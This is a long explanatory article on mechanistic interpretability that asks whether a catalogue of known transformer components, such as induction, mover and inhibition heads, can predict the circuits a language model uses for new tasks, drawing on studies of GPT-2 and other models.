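# Predicting new neural-network circuits from a catalogue of known mechanisms

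## What would a catalogue of mechanisms contain, and what could it predict?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Its most detailed results on language models concern narrow tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name or continuing a list of months. For each task, researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of the model's parts, with the connections between them, that performs most of the computation for that task. Finding a circuit takes many experiments, and language models perform too many tasks for researchers to trace them one at a time. If the same parts recur in different circuits, a catalogue of the known ones might let a researcher predict the circuit for a new task, or at least know where to look first.

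### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads them, computes something and adds the result back in, so the vector at each position is a running total of what the earlier layers have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The paper treats it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model considers it as the next token.

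Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head spreads a fixed amount of weight over the current and earlier tokens (its attention pattern), reads from the tokens with high weight, and writes a transformed version of what it read into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing which tokens to read from and determining what to copy from them are separate operations. The choice of tokens depends on how well a "query" vector at the current position matches the "key" vector of each available token, while the copied content depends on "value" vectors. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, and which of these it affects matters a great deal in a circuit.

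Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each position separately, and each block contains thousands of neurons. A catalogue could list whole blocks or single neurons, but listing neurons would make it much longer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with roughly two to four billion parameters. These models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

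A third possible unit is the feature, a direction in the model's activity that often responds to a recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activity from a few directions at a time. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found one feature common to "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve", whose positions in their series all end in a 2. Features are also the units of attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other on a single prompt.

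### Finding a circuit from scratch

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, which in practice is defined by a dataset of prompts with their right answers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow assumes the model handles all the prompts in a dataset by one mechanism. Because the workflow returns only one circuit per dataset, it cannot show otherwise.

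The simplest experiment is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what the model loses. Setting the component's output to zero is crude, because later components may rely on its average value. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced the output with its average over similar prompts containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They measured the damage using the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, this difference averages 3.56 on their task. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

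Ablation reveals that a component matters but not by which route. Path patching isolates the route. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, use a pair that, in shortened form, reads:

- A: "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to"
- B: "Matthew and Robert had fun. Matthew gave a ring to"

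The researcher runs the model on inputs A and B and stores all the activity. In a third run, on B, the researcher gives one head (the sender) its stored output from A, holds every other head at its stored output from B, and recomputes only the chosen receiver. The researcher then inserts the receiver's new value into a fourth, otherwise normal run on B. Any shift in the logits measures the effect of that single connection. The researcher first finds the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and continues backwards through the model.

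This is slow because each connection needs its own runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching all the connections, or edges, from two forward passes and one backward pass. If e is the signal on an edge in the original prompt, e′ is the signal in the altered prompt and L is the score of interest, the estimated effect of patching the edge is (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e, the change in the signal times the sensitivity of the score to it. The method ranks the edges by the size of this number and keeps the top ones. On one small model, the estimates correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² of 0.27). On average over three tasks, the method still recovered circuits that people had traced by hand better than earlier automated methods did. A later version, EAP-IG,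 averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

Automated discovery methods produce a list of edges with numbers attached. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) says the major downside of these methods is that they don't show what the nodes do. A catalogue could help here even without predicting anything, because a researcher could look up what a head in the new list had done on earlier tasks.

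### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given prompt A above, the model should continue with "Matthew". One method that would work is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small performs this task, and Merullo and colleagues later found the same circuit, with small differences, in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Head numbers below give the layer first, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero.

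The model first detects the repetition. At the second "Robert", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Robert" and write into the residual stream that this token has occurred before, and where. Induction heads provide the same information in two steps. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records at "had" that the preceding token was "Robert". An induction head at the second "Robert" then uses that record to attend to "had". In ordinary text, the head would make "had" more likely as the next word, which is how a model continues a repeated phrase. In IOI, later heads use its output only as a pointer to the first "Robert".

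At the last word, "to", four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend mostly to the second "Robert" and read the information that earlier heads wrote there. Their output feeds the queries of the heads that will choose the answer, making those heads attend less to "Robert". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in this output, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention, by inverting or scrambling each independently. Position has the larger effect, with a weight of 2.31 in their fitted formula for the logit difference, compared with 0.99 for identity. With both signals inverted, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model now favored "Robert" about as strongly as it had favored "Matthew".

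Three mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, select the name. They attend from "to" back to the names, mostly to "Matthew" because of the inhibition, and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed name vectors through each head's copying weights and counted how often the same name appeared among the top five output tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

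Two more heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, look like movers with the sign reversed. These negative mover heads attend to names and lower their scores, which hurts performance by lowering the score of the right answer. GPT-2 Medium has one active negative mover, 19.1. Merullo and colleagues found that it attends only to the second "Robert" and lowers that name's score, which helps performance. By their measure, it is the most important single head for the task. So a catalogue could list the heads from both models under the same role and still be wrong about whether they help or hurt performance.

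Wang and colleagues counted 26 heads in seven classes. With the other heads ablated, these kept 87% of the model's logit difference. That figure slightly overstates how much the heads explain, because the MLP blocks stayed on throughout, and the model cannot do the task at all without the ones above the first layer. A deliberate search also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56. The best-studied circuit in the field is therefore still incomplete, and predictions that start from it have the same gaps.

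### What an entry should record

An entry should contain at least the component's role, its attention pattern, the evidence for the role, the model, and the tasks on which the component has been tested. The attention pattern is the easiest to standardise. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) defines six classes of head by where they attend, including previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. A head belongs to a class if it gives the class's target positions at least 30 times the attention they would get if attention were spread evenly. The threshold is 50 times for membership of the induction circuit and 100 times for the previous-token circuit.

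Some roles also need a test of the head's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it raises that token's logit. The definition of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", doesn't include an attention pattern. Gould and colleagues pass tokens from an ordered series through a head's copying weights and call it a successor head if the correct successor gets the highest score in the series for more than half of the tokens tested.

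With the findings of these groups and of Wang and colleagues filled in, four entries might read as follows.

| | Previous-token head | Induction head | Mover head | Successor head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Marks each token with the one before it | Finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes what followed it | Promotes the token it attends to | Turns an item in an ordered series into the next item |
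| Attention pattern | One position back | The token after the earlier copy | In IOI, from the last word to the names | Not part of the definition |
| Causal evidence | Path patching into the induction heads' keys | Ablation in small models; path patching into the inhibition heads' values | Path patching to the logits | Contribution to low loss on successions in natural text |
| Example | 2.2 and 4.11, GPT-2 small | 5.5 and 6.9, GPT-2 small | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, GPT-2 small | 12.0, Pythia-1.4B |
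| Tested on | IOI, random tokens | IOI, repeated random tokens | IOI | Eight kinds of series, including numbers, days, months and letters |

The catalogue needs a row for causal evidence, though it would be easy to leave out. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows why. Xu selected heads by attention pattern in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, and then ablated them. Pythia 1B has heads with a textbook mover pattern on IOI, one of them very sharp. Removing the top five raised accuracy by 7 points, so the heads track the answer but don't produce it.

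The same experiments show why a catalogue should record the model. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy on IOI by 82 points in Pythia 1B, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B and 26 in OLMoE 1B-7B. The most important group was the inhibition heads in OLMo and the mover heads in OLMoE. The numbers warrant some caution, because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on sentences of much the same form. The comparison between the three larger models does not depend on the 57% figure.

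Evidence for a role can also get stronger with time, so each entry should include a date. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small models, but mainly correlational evidence for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in larger models, though on a synthetic task. Removing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

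The name for a head's role can change with further study. Head 10.7 was first called a negative name mover because researchers found it while studying a task about names. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined it on ordinary web text and found a more general behavior. When earlier layers are about to repeat a word from the context, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of a second "love". This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect and also covers the "anti-induction heads" that others had described separately. Researchers have also divided induction heads into separate types. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When the single-token heads are ablated, models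 paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied word for word. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) argues for another type, which detects that a token has occurred before but doesn't complete a pattern.

Existing software can handle storage. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a library, puts the output of thirteen discovery algorithms into one common file format. People, or agents doing the same experiments, still have to supply the roles and the evidence behind them.

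### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose a researcher has such a catalogue for GPT-2 small and wants to study a task whose circuit nobody has traced. In this task, a prompt names three cities and mentions two of them again, and the model should supply the third. The catalogue could support four predictions, each of which can be wrong even if the others are right.

**Which roles appear.** The task resembles IOI, so we would expect duplicate-token or induction heads, inhibition heads and movers. This is the least demanding prediction, and it can hold after changes that make the other predictions fail. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports on several training runs of small models that fill in masked words. Every run produced one dominant head attending to the left neighbour, one attending to the right, and a group of induction heads in later layers, but the positions of these heads varied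 between runs.

A prediction could also name the exact components that fill these roles, for example that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do the moving. Such a prediction only makes sense within one trained model, because head 9.6 in another model is an unrelated component with the same layer and head number. It would also save the most searching.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a circuit as a group of heads in which an earlier head writes some structure into the stream and a later one reads it. A prediction about connections specifies which head writes, which head reads and by what route, such as inhibition heads acting on the mover heads' queries. Someone who knew in 2021 that induction heads promote the next word of a repeated phrase might have guessed that they would take part in the IOI circuit, but would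 probably have connected them to the output rather than to the inhibition heads, which they actually feed.

A catalogue could predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone ablates a component or alters the input. If the inhibition heads steer the movers, ablating the inhibition heads should leave the model choosing among the three cities roughly at random. These predictions matter most to anyone who wants to repair or control a model, but they can fail even when the wiring diagram is correct. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had been doing little took over the copying. A prediction about inputs was more successful. The circuit finds the answer by detecting repetition, so repeating the other name too should confuse it. When an extra sentence repeated that name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name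 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Reusable parts or a new mechanism each time

The case for a catalogue rests on the hope, expressed by Merullo and colleagues, that a fairly small number of general building blocks may explain much of what language models do. They tested this hope by comparing the IOI circuit with the circuit for a second task, naming the colour of a listed object. Some parts also recur across models, which lends further support. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) interprets the recurrence of induction heads and similar circuits as a sign that they implement stable algorithms and are not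 accidents of training.

Merullo and colleagues also describe the most pessimistic case, in which the model handles each task differently. A complete set of circuits would then be about as hard to learn from as the model itself, and a catalogue would not help with a new task. Xu's results suggest a somewhat similar picture for transfer between models. Across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve combinations depended on the same kind of head to a comparable degree. The results still allow for reuse between tasks within one model, since previous-token heads were the most important group on three of the four tasks in OLMoE.

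The truth could easily lie between the two, with a few very common parts and a long tail of special ones. A catalogue would then predict the common parts correctly every time but be of little use for the rest. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to make falsifiable predictions before anyone traces the new circuit, because role names are so loose that almost any late head that raises the right answer's score can be called a mover once its effect is known. The number of attempts also matters. Xu acknowledges that trying one head type after another until an ablation hurts performance could look like a fishing expedition, and responds by ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers as a control. Those controls show that a chosen group of heads has a real effect, but not that anyone could have named the group beforehand.

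The tracing method must also be fixed in advance, because it partly determines what counts as the "true" circuit. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same tasks with two attribution methods and found that the two circuits shared on average only 23% of their combined components. A forecaster who could choose the method afterwards could pick whichever better matched the forecast. If an AI model makes the forecast, the target circuit must be one the model has not already seen described. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, including the classes of heads and their numbers. Errors in the answer suggest that GPT-5 was recalling the circuit from memory. It credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley, and it lists 5.8 as a standard induction head, whereas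 Wang and colleagues listed 5.5 and considered 5.8 a borderline case.

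## Has a circuit found for one task predicted the circuit for another?

In the best-documented case, the circuit for one task mostly predicted the circuit for another, although the researchers chose the second task because it resembled the first. Merullo and colleagues traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, then traced the circuit for a second task in the same model and compared the two. Their 2023 paper includes no forecast made before they traced the second circuit, so readers have to infer afterwards what the IOI circuit would have predicted. In one of their experiments, however, the IOI circuit did imply a definite result in advance, and that result occurred.

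### The Colored Objects task

In the second task, Colored Objects, each prompt starts with a solved example to show the format. A typical prompt then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. Merullo and colleagues built the prompts from 17 household objects and eight colours, without repeating an object or colour within a list. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

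The Colored Objects prompts look nothing like IOI sentences, but in both tasks the model has to pick one item from a short list and copy it. Both also contain a useful repetition. IOI repeats the wrong name, and Colored Objects mentions the object being asked about in both the list and the question.

Merullo and colleagues ran path patching on the new task in the same order as for IOI. They patched into the logits and found mover heads that supply almost all of the logit difference, including 28% from head 15.14 and 13% from head 16.15. The strongest movers were largely the same heads as in IOI, but here they copied colours.

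Merullo and colleagues next examined what controls the movers' queries, and here the circuits differ. Instead of the inhibition heads, Colored Objects relies on what they named content gatherer heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the question and pass on which object it is. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to that word, the model chose roughly at random among the three colours. When they patched one step further back, into the content gatherers' values, they again found duplicate-token and induction heads.

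| Role | In IOI | In Colored Objects | A forecast based on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect the repeated name | Detect the repeated object | Right, with largely the same heads |
| Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) | Turn the movers away from the repeated name | Somewhat active, but send no useful signal | Wrong |
| Content gatherer heads | No part in the circuit | Tell the movers which object to look for | Absent |
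| Mover heads | Copy the right name | Copy a colour | Right, with largely the same heads |
| Negative mover head (19.1) | Most important single head | About 1% of the logit difference | Wrong about its importance |

In total, the circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Merullo and colleagues caution that there is no settled rule for deciding whether a component belongs to a circuit, and that dividing the computation into different steps could change the result.

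The 78% figure also makes prediction look more successful than the table does. The heads that differ act at the stage where the model decides which item to copy. Someone predicting from the IOI circuit would have got the beginning and end right but the middle wrong, and would have had no entry for the content gatherers. They would probably also have expected the model to do well, assuming that the inhibition heads were ruling out the wrong colours.

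### Repairing the circuit

The inhibition might be missing only because the inhibition heads, though still connected to the movers, lack the right input. If so, supplying that input by hand should make the rest of the circuit behave as it does in IOI. To test this, Merullo and colleagues overwrote the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover at the last token of the prompt. In the pencil example, each of the four heads would put half its attention on "black" and half on "yellow", the two wrong colours. The rest of the model ran as usual.

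Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the change introduced no new mistakes. Overwriting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and overwriting only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

The accuracy figures alone would not show much about the circuit, because the experimenters told the model which two of its three options were wrong, and a crude push against those options would also have raised accuracy. The negative mover supplies such a push, since it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are more informative because in IOI they work mainly through the movers. The IOI circuit therefore implies that the movers should attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer.

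Both changes occurred. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the logits in favour of the right answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads that the researchers had not overwritten, those with a larger direct effect on the answer before the intervention tended to gain more from it (a rank correlation of 0.69). One inhibition head, 12.3, affects the logits directly, but too little to account for the improvement.

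The repair is better evidence for reuse than the 78% overlap. A shared head shows only that both tasks need something from it, and as Li and Subramani note, tasks count as sharing a head even if they rely on different features inside it. The repair also tested a connection between heads. It began from a state that the model had not reached on its own in Colored Objects, and the IOI circuit correctly implied which later heads would change and in which direction. If the 25 shared heads did unrelated jobs in the two tasks, there would be no reason to expect the mover heads to respond this way.

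More recent work gives further reasons not to rely on overlap alone. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used in several tasks often produces a different output in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested the connections between heads directly. They gave models the same three facts about which points in a small network are linked, and changed only the question. The question was either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether A links directly to C. They then slightly changed the output of an early head and measured how later heads responded. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon model with fixed weights, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a second head and almost eliminated its influence on a third.

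Mohapatra and Bassett also tested how far such a measurement helps with prediction. For each prompt, they built two maps from changes in an earlier head to changes in a later head, one before and one after an internal edit that switches which fact the model reads. In Gemma-2-9B, the map for the matching condition predicted the later head's response with 53.6% less error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen3-14B, the reduction was only 5.0%. So a connection recorded on one task may carry over to another well or badly, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Medium, the connection between the inhibition heads and the movers carried over well enough to repair the task.

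It is unclear why the model doesn't use its inhibition heads here without help. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns isn't complete by layers 12 and 13, where these heads are, so the heads have nothing to act on. A catalogue entry that recorded only a head's role would not reveal this kind of problem.

### The same connection in a third task

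Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, followed the link between inhibition and mover heads into another setting, mainly in GPT-2 small. They first asked whether the link is visible in the model's weights. An existing measure, the composition score, compares the weight matrix W₁ with which one head writes to the residual stream and the matrix W₂ with which a later head reads from it:

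CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

The bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. The score was useless for whole heads, because pairs known to interact were no more likely to score high than random pairs. The researchers then split each head's matrices into 64 one-dimensional parts and scored each part separately. One part of inhibition head 8.6, paired with mover head 9.9, scored five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the top part of a single inhibition head usually weakened the mover heads' preference for the right name by 7 to 14%.

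Each of these parts carries a very simple signal. Merullo and colleagues could make the mover avoid either the first name or the second by moving the output of head 8.10 along its single direction, regardless of which names were in the prompt. This is the position signal already known from IOI. Because it doesn't depend on the names, the model might use it for other lists.

They tested this on the Laundry List task, where the model has to recall an item from a list. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and its accuracy depends heavily on where the item appears. The model indexes the items with a three-dimensional part of its activity, which has too little room to keep the items in a long list distinct. Manipulating this signal often raised accuracy by over 20%. A connection first described for IOI therefore explained a weakness on a new task and suggested a way to reduce it.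 This successfully predicted behaviour but left most of the Laundry List circuit unspecified.

Researchers may also be able to predict connections directly from the weights. Once the researchers knew which part of one head carried the signal, they searched for other heads that used the same route and recovered almost the whole IOI circuit without running the model. But they already knew the circuit, which made the search much easier to guide and to check. For an untraced circuit, the method would have to separate the connections that matter for the task from all the others that the weights allow.

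### How similar do the tasks have to be?

Merullo and colleagues say they already understood the Colored Objects task from earlier work and had noticed that solving it called for a strategy like the one in the IOI circuit. Choosing such a task was a reasonable way to find out whether reuse ever happens, but it means that the 78% can't serve as an estimate for a typical pair of tasks.

Circuits predict each other better when their tasks are more similar. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced two variants of IOI in which the other name is also repeated. Both variants used every component and connection of the original circuit, plus some extra connections for the new repetition. The overlap in connections was 91.66% for one variant and 84.61% for the other. A forecast that copied the original circuit would have had all the right heads but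 missed some of the connections.

For less similar tasks, the appendices to the 2023 study compare GPT-2 Medium's circuits for "greater than" and world capitals with those for IOI and Colored Objects. In both cases the paper states its expectation first, so the prediction can be scored.

In the "greater than" task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits from 33 to 99 make sense. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that MLP blocks do most of this computation, so Merullo and colleagues expected the circuit to overlap very little with the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. Of the 18 components they found, 3 also appear in the IOI circuit and 4 in the Colored Objects circuit. The three shared with IOI are induction heads, which pick up the repeated "17". The expectation was right, but it came from a circuit for the same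 task in a smaller model, so it is better evidence for prediction between models of one family than for prediction between tasks.

Predicting the circuit for world capitals was riskier, because completing "The capital of France is" requires a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. Previous research had suggested that early MLP blocks add facts about France to its token and that later heads extract the right one. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the mover heads might do the extracting. They found seven heads in this role, four of which also act as movers in both IOI and Colored Objects. The earlier stages are mostly MLP blocks, and only 4 of the circuit's 16 components are shared.

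The forecast of roles was therefore good, but a forecast of exact heads would have been mediocre, and its accuracy would have depended on which movers the forecaster named. The five strongest movers in IOI are 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15. Of these, only 19.15 is among the seven main heads for capitals, though 15.14 and 17.4 make smaller contributions. The other three shared heads are movers that matter less in IOI.

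These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 78% counts only attention heads while the others include MLP blocks. Counting heads alone, "greater than" shares 3 of its 9 heads with IOI and 4 with Colored Objects, and capitals shares 4 of 7 with both. The drop from the similar pair to the dissimilar ones is still large, but smaller than the drop from 78% to 17 or 25%. A good part of what the IOI circuit fails to predict is in the MLP blocks, where it is almost no help.

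Merullo and colleagues had also seen some relevant results before forming the two expectations. They mention preliminary work on predicting larger numbers and on capitals, in which they saw virtually no overlap with the IOI circuit. For capitals, the fuller tracing found more overlap than this, in the form of the four shared movers.

### The same two tasks in larger models

Merullo and colleagues repeated the first step of path patching, from heads to logits, in the two larger models of the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also in the top ten for Colored Objects. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, the two top tens had no heads in common.

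The roles that heads played were more stable across the two tasks than the set of important heads. All five shared heads in GPT-2 Large are movers. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top IOI heads acted as movers on both tasks and one as a negative mover, though none of these five ranked in the top ten for Colored Objects. The proposed explanation is that a larger model has more routes to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

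If that is right, a catalogue's most useful prediction, which heads a circuit uses, gets worse as models grow, and all four GPT-2 models are tiny by current standards. But the evidence for the trend is thin. It covers one pair of tasks and only the last stage of the circuit, and a top-ten list leaves out any head ranked eleventh or lower. The claim about roles is also open to doubt because the labels can be loose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* re-examined a published previous-token head in Pythia-160M on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

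*Test, then Route* (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B follows an if-then rule given in the prompt. One group of heads tests whether the condition holds, and a later group routes the matching answer to the output. Of the top ten IOI movers in this model, three are also routing heads and none are testing heads. As with world capitals, this task shares some late copying components with IOI but few earlier ones. The paper calls the contrast only suggestive, because the IOI movers are individually weak in this model and three of the ten show no tendency to copy.

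### Off-by-one addition

A catalogue might also help with a task that uses a known mechanism in a more abstract form. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where each answer is one more than the true sum, so the pattern calls for 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and improved with more examples. Most of the analysis concerns Gemma-2 9B, which answered 86% of the prompts correctly given 16 examples.

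To isolate the extra step, the researchers paired each prompt with a version containing correct sums, and used path patching to find the heads that turn the answer from 7 back to 6. They found 18 heads in three groups, which they interpret as follows:

1. At each "=", the early layers prepare the ordinary answer, so after "1+1=" the model expects "2". The next token is "3". Previous-token heads at the "3" look back at the "=" and record the discrepancy.
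2. At the final "=", six heads attend to the answers of the earlier sums, read this record and write "add one" into the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
3. Four consolidation heads in the last two layers weigh the ordinary answer against the shifted one. This group is the least understood.

The first two groups are arranged like an ordinary induction circuit, but they retrieve a function instead of a particular token and apply it to a number that may not have occurred before.

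Ye and colleagues noticed this resemblance after tracing the circuit. Their paper presents the path patching results first, then notes the similarity and turns it into a hypothesis. They had some expectations beforehand, since earlier research on misleading examples had described "false induction heads" that copy wrong labels, and they credit that research as a large part of their motivation. But they did not predict the circuit, and used the catalogue only to interpret heads they had already found.

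A forecast that copied the ordinary induction circuit would have been right about the heads' roles but wrong about the wiring. It would have connected the previous-token heads to the later heads' keys, whereas the route that Ye and colleagues traced runs into the values. Predicting which heads were involved would have been harder still. Other researchers had already catalogued "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of whatever task the examples demonstrate, and these would have been obvious candidates. But in Llama-2 7B, where both lists are available, the function vector heads share no members with the function induction heads. The function vector heads sit before layer 20 and the function induction heads in layers 29 to 31.

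The hypothesis led to two testable predictions. The first was that if the six heads write "add one", removing them should restore ordinary arithmetic. When they were removed, off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Removing six random heads made little difference. The second prediction was that adding the heads' output to an unrelated prompt such as "2=2, 3=?" should shift the answer from 3 to 4. Each head contributed only part of the function, for example by promoting all digits larger than the input or by suppressing the input itself, but together with three weaker heads they produced the full function. The circuit as a whole is still incomplete, with a faithfulness of 78.4%. A later search for missing heads raised faithfulness to 89%, and two of the heads it added fit none of the three groups.

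The researchers then kept the six heads fixed and removed them on four other kinds of task:

- adding a different offset, such as two
- multiple-choice questions where the answer is always one letter later than the correct one
- a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet
- addition in base 8

In every case, accuracy on the unusual task dropped substantially and the model moved back towards the ordinary answer. So the heads identified on one task correctly predicted which heads would matter on others, including tasks that used letters instead of numbers.

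The prediction was incomplete for letter tasks. With the six heads removed, accuracy was still 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on a cipher with a shift of two. Removing the three weaker heads as well reduced both to about zero. Those three heads came from the original addition task, so they count as part of the prediction, but someone who had predicted only the six would have missed them.

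Base 8 was the most revealing test. For two-digit sums, the base-8 answer is sometimes the same as the base-10 answer and otherwise needs a correction to one or both digits. The model left the answer alone 93% of the time when no correction was needed, but when one was needed, it failed to make the right one more than 80% of the time. With the heads removed, it never corrected anything. The known mechanism therefore accounts for the model's occasional successes. Its simplicity also helps to explain the failures, because it can add a fixed amount but can't reliably determine when a correction is needed.

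These results don't predict a whole circuit. Removing the heads shows that they matter on the new tasks, but nobody traced what feeds into them there or what else those tasks require. All four tasks end with some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the mechanism covers other functions. Three other models contain the same groups of heads with small variations. In Llama-2, their combined effect is closer to adding two than adding one, which may be why the model gets only 6% of the single-digit problems right.

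### Choosing the heads before seeing the new task

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the proportions shifted its preference between two answer words, such as "yes" and "no". They selected the eight heads that best accounted for the shift, then tested them on a task in ordinary English. In this task, each of sixteen reports supports one of two states (an item being open or closed, say), and the model has to answer whether one state has more supporting reports than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

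The researchers chose these heads without using the second task, and the random sets give a fair baseline, so this is a real prediction of components, though the effect is small. Because both tasks end in "yes" or "no", some of the heads may only influence the choice between those two words. Li and colleagues found that transfer could also fail between much more similar cases. When they selected eight heads on one ordering of the letters and used them to reproduce the effect on another, the scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model unchanged.

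Partial matches like this seem to be common when researchers compare searches on related tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined models' tendency to reuse words from the prompt, across many kinds of relation between words. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a shared component that also worked for other relations. A catalogue built from a few of these searches could have predicted that component for the next relation, but it would have predicted the heads specific to that relation less reliably.

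## How can a correct prediction be told from ordinary overlap?

Some components appear in nearly every circuit, so someone could predict many of the right ones without understanding the task. To judge a match, we need to know how well an uninformed guess would have scored and whether the task has a single right circuit. Recent evidence suggests that tasks often don't.

### Two measures of overlap and a chance level

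For two circuits A and B, intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of components they share by the number that appear in either:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The share of the smaller circuit has the same numerator but a different denominator:

share = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

In GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. They share 25 heads, and 32 heads appear in at least one of them. The IoU is therefore 25/32, or 78%, while the shared heads make up 25/28, or 89%, of the smaller circuit.

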